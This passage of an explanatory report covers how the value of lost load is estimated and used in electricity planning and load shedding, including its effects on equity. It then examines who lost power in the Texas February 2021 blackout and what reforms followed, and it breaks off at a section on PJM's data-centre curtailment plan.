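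Those figures leave out everyone who said they would not use the service. Some had already prepared for outages, and some objected to paying for something they thought power companies should guarantee. Analysts often drop such answers. The rest included people who said that two hours would not trouble them or that they could not pay. When Matsubara and colleagues put the rest back in, the median payment for an announced outage fell from 718 yen to 98 yen, which would bring the VOLL down to about 68 yen per kWh. How analysts treat people who decline the service therefore affects the result more than whether the outage comes with a warning.

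Economists can estimate the value of reliability from what people buy instead of asking them hypothetical questions. Rooftop solar panels normally keep a house running in a blackout only if they have a battery. Brown and Muehlenbachs used the choice between panels with and without a battery to estimate what Californian households would pay for reliability, after allowing for the battery's savings on ordinary bills. Battery capacity rose by 45 per cent in the areas that the shut-offs hit, and the implied value of lost load (VOLL) was about $4,292 per MWh. The method works less well where outages are rare. Matsubara and colleagues expected it to exaggerate VOLL in Japan, because households there would hardly ever use the equipment, so its cost per hour of avoided outage would appear very high.

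Analysts can also estimate the cost of an outage from lost output. For a business, this means lost profit, including the cost of damaged equipment and extra labour (Macmillan, Wilson and colleagues, 2023, *Shedding light on the economic costs of long-duration power outages*). For a household, analysts usually count the leisure hours the outage spoils and value them at people's hourly wage.

ACER's *Security of EU electricity supply* (2024) describes a study of how member states apply the official method and concludes that the choice of how to question consumers can, by itself, change the VOLL fivefold.

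Britain's newest figure is £23,271 per MWh, from NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, which the Energy Networks Association published. A 2011 study found almost the same value, £23,575 in today's money, but the agreement is partly luck. People now want less compensation for a short power cut, perhaps because their phones and laptops have batteries, and they also use less electricity. VoLL is the compensation divided by electricity use, so the two changes cancelled out.

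Dividing by consumption can reverse the ranking of two outages. NERA found that people mind losing power more in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the value per MWh is lower. An operator who followed the per-MWh figures would conclude that winter is the better time to cut people off. NERA asks whether the industry should stop quoting VOLL per MWh.

### How income enters the price

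Several of these methods take ability to pay into account. Murphy and Kwoka's *Equity in Energy Resilience* uses the example of an eight-hour outage in the San Francisco Bay area. If lost time is valued at lost wages, the same lost working day is worth $60 for a worker in the bottom tenth of earners, on $15,000 a year, and $2,138 for one in the top tenth, on $534,600.

Surveys and purchases also put a higher value on power for richer households. Willingness to pay rose with income in the Japanese survey and in the American utility surveys that Macmillan and colleagues review. In California, Brown and Muehlenbachs estimated $2,477 per MWh for the bottom quarter of the income distribution and $5,239 for the top quarter, where the new batteries were concentrated. A household that buys no battery may not mind outages or may lack the money, and sales records don't distinguish between the two.

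Nepal had scheduled power cuts from 2007 to 2016, which may have cost it up to 7 per cent of its economic output a year. Less than a year after the cuts ended, researchers asked households across the country what they would pay each month to avoid a return to the cuts. In *How Valuable is the Reliability of Residential Electricity Supply in Low-Income Countries*, Alberini, Steinbuks and Timilsina report an average of $1.11, or 65 per cent of the average monthly bill. About 26 per cent of households would pay nothing. The resulting value of lost load was 5 to 15 Nepalese rupees per kWh, or roughly $47 to $140 per MWh.

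California's figure is at least thirty times higher. Different outages and methods explain some of that gap, but it seems unlikely that outages are thirty times easier to bear in Nepal. Alberini and colleagues note that Nepal's figure was below the cost of the extra supply needed to prevent load shedding, so on a strict comparison of the two, ending the cuts would not have been worth the money.

Households that owned batteries or solar equipment reported a lower willingness to pay for the grid, presumably because they needed it less. When the researchers included what these households had spent on the equipment, the value of lost load (VOLL) rose to between 9 and 22 rupees. Unreliable supply can therefore lower the measured value of reliable supply, because it pushes people who can afford it to buy their own equipment.

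### From a price to a reliability target

VOLL matters beyond the control room because planners use it to decide how many power plants a country should have. Let *K* be the capacity in megawatts, *c* the yearly cost of one more megawatt and *V* the VOLL. The planner wants to minimise the cost of capacity plus the cost of outages:

*cK* + *V* × EENS

One extra megawatt supplies one extra megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage, so over a year it reduces EENS by as many megawatt-hours as there are hours in the LOLE. It saves *V* × LOLE and costs *c*. The planner should keep building while the saving is larger than the cost and stop when they are equal, which gives

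optimal LOLE = *c* ÷ *V*

If a megawatt of new capacity costs $60,000 a year and VOLL is $20,000 per MWh, the best LOLE is 3 hours a year. If VOLL is $10,000 per MWh, it is 6 hours. This calculation assumes the new plant always works when needed and ignores fuel costs.

The British standard is also 3 hours. According to *Capacity Market reset*, a summary of the 2026 auction rules by the law firm CMS, the government puts the net cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt a year. Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues (2016), in *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions*, match the 3-hour standard to a VOLL of £17,000. Dividing £49,000 by £17,000 gives 2.9 hours, while using NERA's newer figure gives 2.1 hours. The comparison is rough because the amounts are in different years' prices, but a government that accepted NERA's figure would have a case for a stricter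 target.

The government has kept the 3-hour standard but may not be aiming for it in practice. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) urges ministers to review the standard, because the amounts of capacity that governments have actually chosen reflect a different appetite for risk from the one the standard implies.

In the United States, the reliability standard and the VOLL used in pricing are further apart. Brown and Muehlenbachs cite an estimate that the one-day-in-ten-years standard makes sense only if VOLL is between $100,000 and $700,000 per MWh. The VOLL behind the wholesale price cap in Texas was $5,000 when they wrote. If a megawatt of capacity costs $60,000 a year, a VOLL of $5,000 would justify 12 hours of shortage a year. The standard therefore did not come from the prices that the same industry uses elsewhere. Regulators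 may think a blackout does harm that no customer would include in a survey answer, such as crime or lost trust in government, or they may just not want to be blamed for one.

Differences in household income change the target that the formula produces. With capacity at $60,000, the Californian estimate for the poorest quarter of households would justify about 24 hours of shortage a year, and the estimate for the richest quarter about 11. No planner sets separate targets by income, since everyone on a grid shares the same power plants. But planners do decide place by place where to bury a cable or build a second line, and Murphy and Kwoka argue that cost-benefit tests of this kind steer such spending towards wealthier neighbourhoods.

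### Cutting the cheapest customers first

If VOLL differs between customers, an operator can reduce the total loss by first cutting power to those with the lowest values. Ovaere and colleagues simulated this on a small network with five locations, using survey data from Norway, Great Britain and the United States. They compared an operator who applies one VOLL to everyone with operators who have more detailed values. An operator with a separate VOLL for each location first cuts power to the locations where it is lowest. An operator with separate VOLLs for homes and businesses, and the equipment to switch them individually, first cuts power to the customers with the lowest VOLL.

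| Survey data | Saving, by place | Saving, by customer | Gini, one VOLL | Gini, by place | Gini, by customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 20% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Great Britain | 3% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| United States | 11% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The savings are shares of the total expected cost, which includes the cost of operators' precautions against outages. They are large for Norway and the United States because homes there have a far lower VOLL than businesses. On a winter weekday afternoon in the United States, the VOLL of a small business is about 300 times that of a home.

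Nearly all the extra outages fell on homes. With Norwegian data and customer-level cuts, homes at one node went from about 1 minute without power a year to 128, while businesses almost never lost supply. The average for the whole network rose from 1.9 minutes to 27.9, because cutting homes had become cheaper than paying for precautions. With the British and American data, the average stayed the same and only the distribution changed.

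Cutting power by place was both less efficient and less equal than cutting it by customer. The operator repeatedly cut power at the same node, where most of the demand came from homes. The few businesses there also fared badly. In the American case they lost about 20 minutes of power a year, compared with 5 for the homes around them, even though their value of lost load was high. Most utilities could carry out cuts by place today, because they switch whole circuits.

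Letting VOLL vary only with the time of day and the season saved 11 per cent in Norway without this side effect, and the Gini coefficient fell slightly. Ovaere and colleagues leave regulators to make the remaining choice between efficiency and equality "based on society's preferences".

They also point out that VOLL depends on the reliability people are used to. A household that rarely loses power makes no preparations. If the operator starts cutting its power more often because its VOLL is low, it may buy a battery or a generator, and the next survey will find a different VOLL. Evidence from the Nepalese households with batteries suggests that the new VOLL could be even lower.

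### Compensation and contracts

Economists have a serious defence of cutting power first to the customers whose outages cost the least. Suppose a utility has to withhold one MWh, and losing it would cost a shop $20,000 or a group of homes $2,500. Cutting the homes instead of the shop saves $17,500. The shop could then pay the homes $5,000, and both would be better off than if the utility had cut the shop. Someone who cares about the homes should want the efficient cut and the payment rather than an equal share of a larger loss.

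In practice, the payment is rarely made. Texans who lose power at the last stage of an emergency have no contract that pays them for it. Ovaere and colleagues suggest that sufficiently lower tariffs might make worse service acceptable, but the savings they estimate do not depend on customers receiving any of the money. Britain does pay households for prolonged outages, up to £2,165 according to figures from the regulator Ofgem cited in LCP Delta's *Analysing resilience in the UK and around the world* (2026). But a household gets nothing extra for losing power so that a business can keep it. Without a payment, the shop in the example keeps its $20,000 and the homes are $2,500 poorer.

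Priority service, which the economists Hung-po Chao and Robert Wilson set out in 1987, builds the payment into the contract. As Hanser explains, the utility offers a menu of contracts with different levels of reliability at different prices. Each customer picks one, and the utility decides whose power to cut first from those choices rather than from an official's guess about who would mind least. The utility also learns what reliability is worth to people, which it can't discover when everyone pays the same price.

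Suppose a basic contract comes with 10 hours of power cuts a year and a premium one comes with 1 hour, for an extra $35. A home that draws one kilowatt gets 9 more kWh from the premium contract. At the Californian values, that extra power is worth about $22 to a household in the bottom quarter of incomes and $47 to one in the top quarter. The average richer household would therefore buy the premium contract, and the average poorer one would not.

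Defenders can reply that the poorer household keeps $35 for something it needs more, and that forcing it to pay for extra reliability wouldn't help it. This is convincing when an outage means an evening without lights. It is much less convincing when someone in the house depends on an oxygen machine and the family still can't afford the $35. A contract records what the family chose given its budget, but not what it would have chosen with more money.

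Priority service also requires the utility to be able to disconnect each customer individually. Otherwise, neighbours on one circuit lose power together whatever contracts they hold. Ovaere and colleagues expect smart meters to help with this. In Belgium, EnergyVille's *How can electricity shortages be addressed in a fairer way* describes a possible future, within a few years, in which customers choose a tariff according to the reliability they want.

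### One value for everyone

A regulator who distrusts compensation and contracts can give every MWh the same value of lost load (VOLL), as most official uses of VOLL already do. This at least prevents the software from ranking people by income. It also seems a fair way to decide how much capacity to build, because all customers share the result.

A single VOLL is harder to defend for deciding who loses power. In the five-node simulation, the operator using one still spread cuts unequally, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.7, because the network made some places easier to cut. A single VOLL also doesn't reflect real differences in need. New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, concluded in its *Investigation into the Value of Lost Load in New Zealand* (2013) that one figure was an inappropriate measure of the value consumers there place on unserved energy.

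Hanser also shows that if every MWh has the same value, an operator in a shortage should discharge the batteries immediately, since saved energy can never do more good later. If some uses are worth more than others, it can be right to cut low-value uses early and save some charge for high-value ones. With a single VOLL, the best plan may empty a battery to heat swimming pools on the first evening of a three-day shortage and leave nothing for clinics on the last evening.

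### Equity weights

Equity weights keep the estimates of willingness to pay but correct them for income. Murphy and Kwoka trace the idea to work by Pearce in 1971. A common form is

weighted value = VOLL × (average income ÷ household income)^*η*

The exponent *η* (eta) sets how strong the correction is. At 0 there is no correction, and at 1 a household with half the average income counts double. The usual justification is that a dollar matters more to someone with less money.

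Two hypothetical households live in a place where the average income is $60,000. One earns $30,000 and has a VOLL of $2,500. The other earns $120,000 and has a VOLL of $5,000. Without weights, the utility cuts the poorer household first. With *η* at 1, the weighted values are $5,000 and $2,500, so it cuts the richer household first. With *η* at 0.5, both are about $3,536. Economists can study how people's satisfaction changes with income, but a regulator isn't obliged to use their findings when rationing electricity.

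Murphy and Kwoka make a simpler adjustment by comparing losses with budgets. In lost wages and a week's spoiled food, the eight-hour outage costs the low earner $153, or 53 per cent of a weekly budget, and the high earner $2,408, or 23 per cent. The outage therefore harms the low earner more, even though the dollar loss is smaller.

Many economists would prefer to leave VOLL unchanged and give poor households cash, which they can spend on whatever they need most. That would be a good answer if the households received the cash, but the utility has to decide whose power to cut with incomes as they are. Money paid afterwards also can't reverse an injury from a night without heating.

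### Long outages

Most VOLL estimates come from questions about short power cuts. The established British figure is based on scenarios of up to four hours, according to Economic Insight's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long-duration supply interruptions* (2025), a report for a network company in north-west England. But Storm Arwen in 2021 left about 40,000 British customers without power for more than three days. Macmillan and colleagues found few surveys of power cuts longer than a day, partly because researchers doubt that people can value something they have never experienced.

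Economic Insight starts from VOLL and adds the costs that appear as an outage continues. In its worked example, a highly vulnerable household with an electric car loses power for five days, four of them working days. Using VOLL alone, the harm comes to £835. Adding the loss of heating, light and internet access, the inability to cook or charge the car, missed work, spoiled food and a risk to health brings it to £2,304. The health risk adds £5 a day, compared with £35 a day after the first day for being unable to charge the car. The £5 is presumably an average over many vulnerable households, most of which suffer no serious harm, but a utility that used it as a weight would rank charging a car well above protecting a vulnerable person's health.

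Short-outage figures also affect how a utility should divide a shortage over time. Macmillan and colleagues report that the cost of an outage generally rises with its length, but the cost per hour falls. Suppose a group of homes loses $100 in a one-hour outage and $250 in a four-hour outage. In a four-hour shortage, cutting off one group the whole time costs $250, while cutting off four groups for an hour each costs $400. An optimiser using these numbers would leave the same group without power for all four hours. The costs that build up in a long outage, such as £86 of food once it passes 24 hours, are a reason to rotate, but they affect the optimiser's answer only if an engineer includes them in its objective.

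## Load-shedding lists and rotation: Texas in 2021

When a winter storm crippled the Texas grid in February 2021, some utilities ran out of circuits to rotate, and many customers sat in the cold for days while others nearby kept their power. The difference came partly from storm damage and partly from lists the utilities had drawn up before the storm.

### How a utility builds its list

To list the circuits available for manual cuts and rotation, a utility starts with all its circuits and excludes the ones it wants to keep running. It first excludes circuits with automatic relays, because if operators had already switched those off, the relays would have nothing left to disconnect when frequency suddenly fell. It then excludes circuits that serve critical customers.

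Texas Public Radio's *Almost Half Of San Antonio Lost Power During Winter Storm* (2021) describes such a list at CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, which has about 600 circuits in three groups. One group is for frequency management, and another serves military bases, hospitals, police stations and fire stations. The third contains all the other circuits and took the overwhelming majority of the outages.

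FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of a joint federal and industry inquiry, gives the Texas definition of a critical load as one whose service is "crucial for the protection or maintenance of public safety". An engineer can trace which circuit feeds a hospital, but deciding whether a pharmacy or a block of flats full of elderly tenants is also crucial requires a value judgment.

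Neighbours on the same circuit as a critical customer share its protection. A San Antonio circuit serves roughly 1,500 to 3,000 homes and businesses, so one fire station can keep the power on for a couple of thousand customers with no special need. Alison Silverstein, an energy consultant, said that such neighbours are "essentially freeloading" and that the circuits without critical customers tend to serve more low-income residents (Skibell and Lee, 2021, *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*).

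### Why rotation fails

Suppose an invented utility has 2,500 MW of load. It reserves 625 MW, the Texas minimum of 25 per cent, for automatic shedding. Circuits with critical customers carry another 1,125 MW, which leaves a pool of 750 MW. The share of the pool that has to be dark at any moment is

share dark = order ÷ (total load − reserved load − critical load)

An order for 300 MW therefore keeps 40 per cent of the pool without power at any given time. The table shows the effect of larger orders, assuming the utility rotates perfectly and demand stays constant.

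| Order | Share of all load | Share of pool dark | Hours of power a day for a circuit in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 12% | 40% | 14.4 |
| 500 MW | 20% | 67% | 8 |
| 700 MW | 28% | 93% | 1.6 |
| 750 MW | 30% | 100% | 0 |

At 750 MW, the utility can no longer rotate outages because every circuit in the pool is already off. If it could spread the same cut over all 2,500 MW of load, everyone would have power for nearly 17 hours a day. An order above 750 MW would force it to cut power to circuits it had meant to protect.

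Lengthening the critical list has the same effect as a larger order. If the utility adds another 150 MW of circuits to the list, a 300 MW order keeps half of the remaining pool dark instead of 40 per cent. Each addition may be easy to justify, but it lengthens outages for the customers left in the pool.

### The orders of February 2021

ERCOT declared its highest level of emergency at 1:25 a.m. on 15 February, according to Hartley, Medlock and Hung in *The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021*. Demand was forecast to be about as high as on an August afternoon, but for 72 hours instead of the usual four. The cold had also disabled power plants of every kind. FERC and NERC found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was unavailable for more than two days.

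FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that ERCOT ordered cuts of 10,000 to 20,000 MW on 15 and 16 February, or 14 to 28 per cent of its peak load. At the invented utility, cuts of those percentages would keep 47 to 93 per cent of the pool without power. Load shedding in Texas lasted nearly three days. The same storm forced cuts on two neighbouring grids, but the larger cut peaked at 2,718 MW and lasted less than four and a half hours in total. The plans on all three grids assumed much smaller cuts than Texas needed.

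More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC connect most of the deaths to the outages. The causes of death included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

Some utilities ran out of unprotected circuits and began cutting the ones they had reserved for relays. NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads* explains that this was less reckless than it sounds, because each manual cut reduced the total load still running and so raised the share on the untouched relay circuits. Several operators found that this share had reached as much as 60 per cent, when the rule required 25. The excess was itself a danger, because the relays could have disconnected too much load at once and sent the frequency too high.

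The invented utility also has more load on relays than the rule requires. After a cut of 750 MW it still serves 1,750 MW, and the rule requires a quarter of that, about 437 MW, to be on relays. It has 625 MW on relays, so it could move about 188 MW of those circuits into the rotation and still comply. The rotation would grow to about 938 MW, and each circuit in it would get nearly five hours of power a day instead of none. In February 2021 a utility needed approval to move relay circuits into the rotation, and several obtained it during the storm.

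The critical lists also left out most of the gas sites that the inquiry surveyed, because a site had to apply to be listed. The application form excluded "field services", which may have deterred some producers from applying. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. When utilities cut circuits to save the grid, they sometimes cut power to these sites, which cut off fuel to power plants.

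FERC and NERC could not measure how much damage the incomplete lists did, because ordered cuts and storm damage were both cutting power to gas sites at the same time. Loss of power from either cause accounted for a little over a fifth of the fall in gas production. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 per cent had failed or lost output before the first ordered cut. The lists probably made the shortage worse but did not start it.

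### Austin, San Antonio and Dallas

Austin Energy cut off about 200,000 customers at around 2 a.m. on 15 February and told them they were part of a rolling blackout. Later that day, its general manager said the same customers might have no power until Tuesday. The utility explained that it had "no other available non-critical load circuits" to rotate (Clifton, 2021, *Storm deals heavy blow to Austin Energy, other utilities*).

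Downtown Austin stayed lit, and photographs of its bright towers beside the dark streets of East Austin spread on social media. According to *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* (Skibell, 2021), the utility said that the downtown network also supplied a medical centre, a COVID-19 care site and City Hall, so it could not switch off the office towers without switching off those buildings too. The utility asked downtown residents to use as little power as possible.

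Skibell and Lee later obtained the utility's figures for the morning of 16 February. In the downtown ZIP code, 8 per cent of customers had no power, compared with 62 to 77 per cent in two East Austin ZIP codes where low-income Black and Latino residents have historically lived. But some wealthy suburbs had outage rates of 89 to 100 per cent, and across the whole service area Skibell and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages. The figures cover one morning, so they can't show who went without power longest.

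The Austin case is hard to classify as fair or unfair. Nobody has produced evidence that the utility meant to favour offices over homes, and keeping a medical centre running is a good reason to leave a circuit on. But a utility that protects existing facilities also protects whoever lives near them, and the hospital and City Hall are downtown because of earlier decisions, some of them openly discriminatory. A 1928 city ordinance created a "Negro District" east of downtown, and Natasha Harper-Madison, who represented part of East Austin on the city council, argued that such inequities are "built into our infrastructure".

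After a winter storm in 2011, San Antonio's utility, CPS Energy, installed a program to manage load shedding automatically. The utility expected each outage to last 10 to 15 minutes, but the program could not handle the size of the load-shedding order in 2021. Customers had long outages with only brief periods of power between them. About 400,000 of the utility's 866,000 customers lost power at some point, including those cut off by equipment failures.

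Paul Barham, a CPS executive, said that lower-income areas were "absolutely not targeted", but also that the program worked from a predefined set of circuits, "so there was decision making around that". Both statements can be true, because software that doesn't use income data will still reproduce any pattern in the list people give it, including their mistakes. The CPS list left some of the city's water pumps unprotected. The utility cut power to those pumps, and moved them to the critical group only after somebody noticed. As much as 30 per cent of the city lost water because of low pressure and burst pipes.

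Oncor, the largest distribution company in Texas, supplies Dallas. Its spokesperson told Skibell that it had allocated blackouts based only on critical infrastructure and engineering considerations, which is a plain statement of the neutrality claim.

Oncor's chief executive, Allen Nye, gave state lawmakers a different account the same week. "I was concerned about equity from day one," he said, adding that he had ordered his executives to handle outages and repairs evenhandedly. He reported a roughly even split between the city's historically Black south side and its historically white north side. His order was a defensible choice about how to share the burden, but it went beyond engineering. Oncor had no breakdown by ZIP code to offer, so outsiders could not check either account.

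### Homes with medical devices

ERCOT's definition of critical load included customers with life-sustaining equipment at home, and the state's utility commission had two special categories for households with medical needs. But according to Skibell, the law entitled such households only to advance notice of a disconnection.

The size of a circuit explains much of this. Suppose one home in 500 has a device that keeps somebody alive, and these homes are scattered at random. The chance that a circuit with 2,000 homes contains none of them is

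(499 ÷ 500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A rule against cutting off any home with such a device would exempt 98 per cent of circuits and leave almost nothing to shed. If the utility could switch 50 homes at a time, about 90 per cent of the groups would contain no device, and the rule would work. The switching equipment therefore limits whom an operator can protect during an emergency, but beforehand a utility can pay for equipment that switches smaller groups, or somebody can pay for batteries in the homes that need them.

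Advance notice is a poor substitute for power in a sudden emergency. In Austin, the first cuts came little more than half an hour after ERCOT declared an emergency, in the middle of a freezing night. A warning helps a family with a charged battery or a safe place to go, but people without either need the power to stay on.

### Measuring the blackout from space

Utilities did not have to report whom they cut off, and the best public data gave only county totals. In *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, Shah and colleagues (2023) used satellite images of lights at night instead.

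They divided Texas into squares about 450 metres across and worked out how bright each one normally was, using images from January 2020 to January 2021. They removed cloudy and moonlit nights, along with squares where nobody lived. They then averaged the usable images from the four storm nights, 15 to 18 February. Snow was a problem because it reflects light, and Texas looked about twice as bright as usual in the middle of a blackout, so they applied a correction in each snow-covered county. Finally, they calculated a score for each square:

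*z* = (storm brightness − normal brightness) ÷ normal variation

A negative score means the square was darker than usual. To decide which squares had lost power, the researchers tried 16 cut-offs and compared the estimates from each with the number of outages utilities had reported in every county. A cut-off of −1.6 gave the smallest errors. They counted everyone in a square below that score as having lost power, then added up the number of people in each census block group, which in Texas typically has fewer than 2,000 residents.

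The satellite method did well on data that the researchers had not used to set the cut-off. Across 51 Austin ZIP codes, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the utility's figures. When it marked an area of Houston as dark, readings from a company's network of more than 10,000 voltage sensors confirmed the outage 89 per cent of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the areas that had outages. It was unreliable in thinly populated counties, which emit little light even when the power is on. At county level, its errors had almost no correlation with the share of minority or low-income residents, so a simple measurement bias is unlikely to explain the results.

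In the areas with the highest share of minority residents, 33 per cent of people lost power, compared with 18 to 19 per cent in predominantly white areas. Income made almost no difference on its own, with outage rates of 22 to 24 per cent in every fifth of the income range.

The result for income changed when Shah and colleagues used a statistical model to account for several factors at once, including the county. In one version, each extra $10,000 of median household income was associated with about 7.8 per cent higher odds of an outage (the chance of an outage divided by the chance of none). In another, race made little difference among poor areas, but among the wealthiest, the model predicted an outage rate of 30 to 35 per cent for predominantly white areas and 70 to 80 per cent for areas with many minority residents. These predictions are for the extremes of income and racial makeup,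 which presumably describe few real neighbourhoods, and the researchers did not establish why the pattern arose.

### Do protected facilities explain the gap?

One explanation, suggested by Silverstein's account of the blackout, is that white neighbourhoods had more hospitals and police stations, and so more protected circuits. An earlier version of the satellite analysis, which the Rockefeller Foundation published in 2021, partly supports this. In poor and middle-income parts of Texas, predominantly white areas had more than four times as many critical facilities per person as areas with a higher share of minority residents.

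But Shah and colleagues found that having a critical facility in a block group lowered the odds of an outage by only about 16 per cent. In an area with a 33 per cent chance of losing power, that lowers the chance to about 29 per cent. So even if every white area had a facility and no minority area did, facilities would leave most of the gap in outages unexplained.

This calculation may understate the effect, because the researchers knew which block group a hospital was in but not which circuit supplied it. A block group can contain several circuits, and a protected circuit can run through areas with no facility. A proper test would need the utilities' circuit maps, but CPS Energy refused to release a detailed version of its map, citing security.

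### From "four times" to 1.5 to 3 times

The 2021 analysis reported that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to suffer a blackout. The 2023 study replaced that figure with a range of 1.5 to 3 times, but the original still appears in accounts of the storm, including the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity*.

| | 2021 analysis | 2023 study |
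|---|---|---|
| Normal brightness based on | Six monthly averages | 13 months of nightly images |
| Correlation with county outage reports | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Outage rate, high-minority areas | 47% | 33% |
| Outage rate, predominantly white areas | 10–11% | 18–19% |
| Drop in odds with a critical facility | 0–6% | About 16% |

The later numbers are more trustworthy because the method is more careful and its results fit the utilities' reports better. The correction also changed where the gap appeared. In 2021 the racial difference had looked largest in poor areas, at about four times, but in the 2023 model it nearly disappeared there. Anyone using these studies to decide which neighbourhoods need help would therefore be relying heavily on how the images were processed.

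### What the satellite cannot show

The satellite images can't show whether a square went dark because a utility switched off the circuit, a tree fell on the line or the residents left for a hotel. They also give at most one reading a night, and clouds hid about a fifth of the squares on all four nights, so they are weak evidence of how long an outage lasted or whether it rotated.

The findings also cannot show intent. Shah and colleagues describe their work as a diagnosis and deliberately do not explain the cause. When they compared places only with others in the same county, the effect of minority share shrank substantially, which suggests that much of the statewide gap arose because outages were concentrated in the south and east, where more minority residents live. Within Harris County, which includes Houston, the map showed no clear pattern. Old equipment, the location of failed power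 plants or a biased choice of circuits could each have contributed.

The gap was real for those who lived through it, but the remedy depends on its cause. A fairer shedding list would do little if neglected equipment caused the gap, and new power lines would be an expensive fix if the lists caused it.

### Where other studies agree and differ

Other studies measured the blackout differently. *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages* (Grineski, Collins and colleagues, 2023) draws on 753 responses to a telephone survey of households in eight metropolitan areas. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* (Lee, Maron and Mostafavi, 2022) uses mobile-phone activity in Harris County, assuming that it falls when an area has no electricity.

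| Source | What it measured | Race or ethnicity | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Darkness at night, all of Texas | 33% lost power in high-minority areas, 18–19% in white areas | No difference in raw rates; higher odds for richer areas in the model |
| Grineski and colleagues | Hours without power, as people remembered them | 58.6 hours for Black households, 34.8 for white | No clear effect |
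| Lee and colleagues | Fall in daytime phone activity, Harris County | Hardest-hit areas had more Black residents | Hardest-hit areas were poorer |
| Skibell and Lee | Austin Energy's count on one morning | Not tested | No significant link |

The studies that tested race reached similar conclusions, although their methods have different weaknesses. Grineski and colleagues interviewed people five months after the storm, when they may not have remembered well how long their power was out, but satellite measurements don't depend on memory. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness cites another survey, by researchers at Columbia and Stanford, in which Black respondents had 1.7 times the odds of white respondents of losing power for at least 24 hours. A racial difference in who lost power, or for how long, is therefore fairly well established. Its size is less certain, and Grineski and colleagues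 did not find a clear difference for Hispanic households.

The findings on income conflict. Lee and colleagues reported a median household income of $40,853 in the 106 hardest-hit census tracts, compared with $56,429 for the county. But phone activity can fall because people have left home or can't charge their phones, and poorer households may have fewer ways to keep a phone working. The satellite method could instead overstate outages in wealthier areas if residents went to hotels and turned off their lights. Neither study can rule out these effects, so the evidence doesn't establish that utilities left poor areas without power and spared rich ones.

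When nearly everyone loses power, a count of who was affected misses most of the inequality, which is in how long people go without it. A survey by the University of Houston (2021) found that 91 per cent of Harris County residents lost power at some point, for an average of 49 hours. Grineski and colleagues also found that outages lasted longer for households with children (45.7 hours) than for those without (34.3 hours).

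### What changed afterwards

The state legislature responded within months with Senate Bill 3. According to FERC and NERC, the bill required regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical, and only facilities prepared to run in severe weather could qualify. It also required utilities to hold load-shedding drills every summer and winter. State law now also requires the seasonal shares that divide cuts among utilities, and requires the utility commission to sort critical loads into categories for restoring power, according to FindLaw.

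Some proposals would have lengthened the protected list. Vasut's 2021 bill, *H.B. No. 2786*, would have excluded hospitals, nursing homes and assisted living facilities from rolling blackouts. Exempting a building would remove its whole circuit from the rotation unless the utility could isolate the building. NERC recommended grading critical customers instead. Some can go several hours without power and suffer no harm, so a utility could include them in a short rotation and spare them in a long outage.

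ERCOT changed its rules to let utilities use relay circuits for manual cuts as long as enough load stays on relays. Under this rule, utilities could have used their surplus relay circuits in February 2021 without special permission. Utility Dive reports that a later law requires data centres and other large loads to accept cuts during load shedding.

Austin Energy has been dividing its circuits into smaller ones. KUT's *Austin Energy says it's trying to better target who gets power shut* describes a sectionaliser, a device that can split a circuit of 100 homes into two groups of 50. Smaller groups let a utility match an order more closely. If it has to cut 1 MW and its smallest circuit carries 1.5 MW, about 100 more homes lose power than necessary. Smaller groups also let the utility protect a hospital without protecting the whole neighbourhood. If half of the invented utility's 1,125 MW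 of critical load actually serves neighbours of critical sites, and the utility can separate them, the pool for rotation grows from 750 to about 1,312 MW. An order for 750 MW then leaves each circuit with roughly ten hours of power a day.

Smart meters could in principle disconnect individual homes. But according to Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, the systems behind them could process only a couple of thousand requests a day in 2021, and the storm would have required millions.

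Reporting improved less. The utility commission opened an investigation into who had lost power, and Senate Bill 3 required it to examine whether utilities had followed their load-shedding plans. Utilities must also explain the procedures to customers and tell them how to apply for critical-care status, as Bluebonnet Electric Cooperative does on its website. But the provisions that FERC and NERC list do not require a utility to publish which neighbourhoods it cut off and for how long. A utility could follow its plan exactly and still leave the same people without power, and the public would again need satellite data to find out.

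There are good engineering reasons to expect these changes to help, but little evidence that they have made outages shorter or fairer. Austin's history is a reason for caution, because the utility also divided circuits after the 2011 storm and doubled their number over the following decade, yet it could not rotate outages in 2021. San Antonio's automated program was also an improvement made after 2011. When KUT asked whether Austin was now better prepared for a similar storm, the utility's deputy general manager could not give a definitive answer. Drills can test whether staff and software carry out the plan, but finding out who bears the outages would require a large ordered cut and records for each circuit that separate ordered outages from storm damage.

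## Who may decide the order of cuts: the dispute over data centres

Before the 2021 storm, few Texans could have known which circuits their utility planned to switch off. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, by contrast set out its order of cuts in writing in August 2026, when it asked the federal regulator, FERC, to approve a plan to cut power to some new data centres before other customers. Eight weeks later FERC rejected most of the plan. The dispute was about both who should lose power first and who has the authority to decide.

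### Why PJM wanted a new rule

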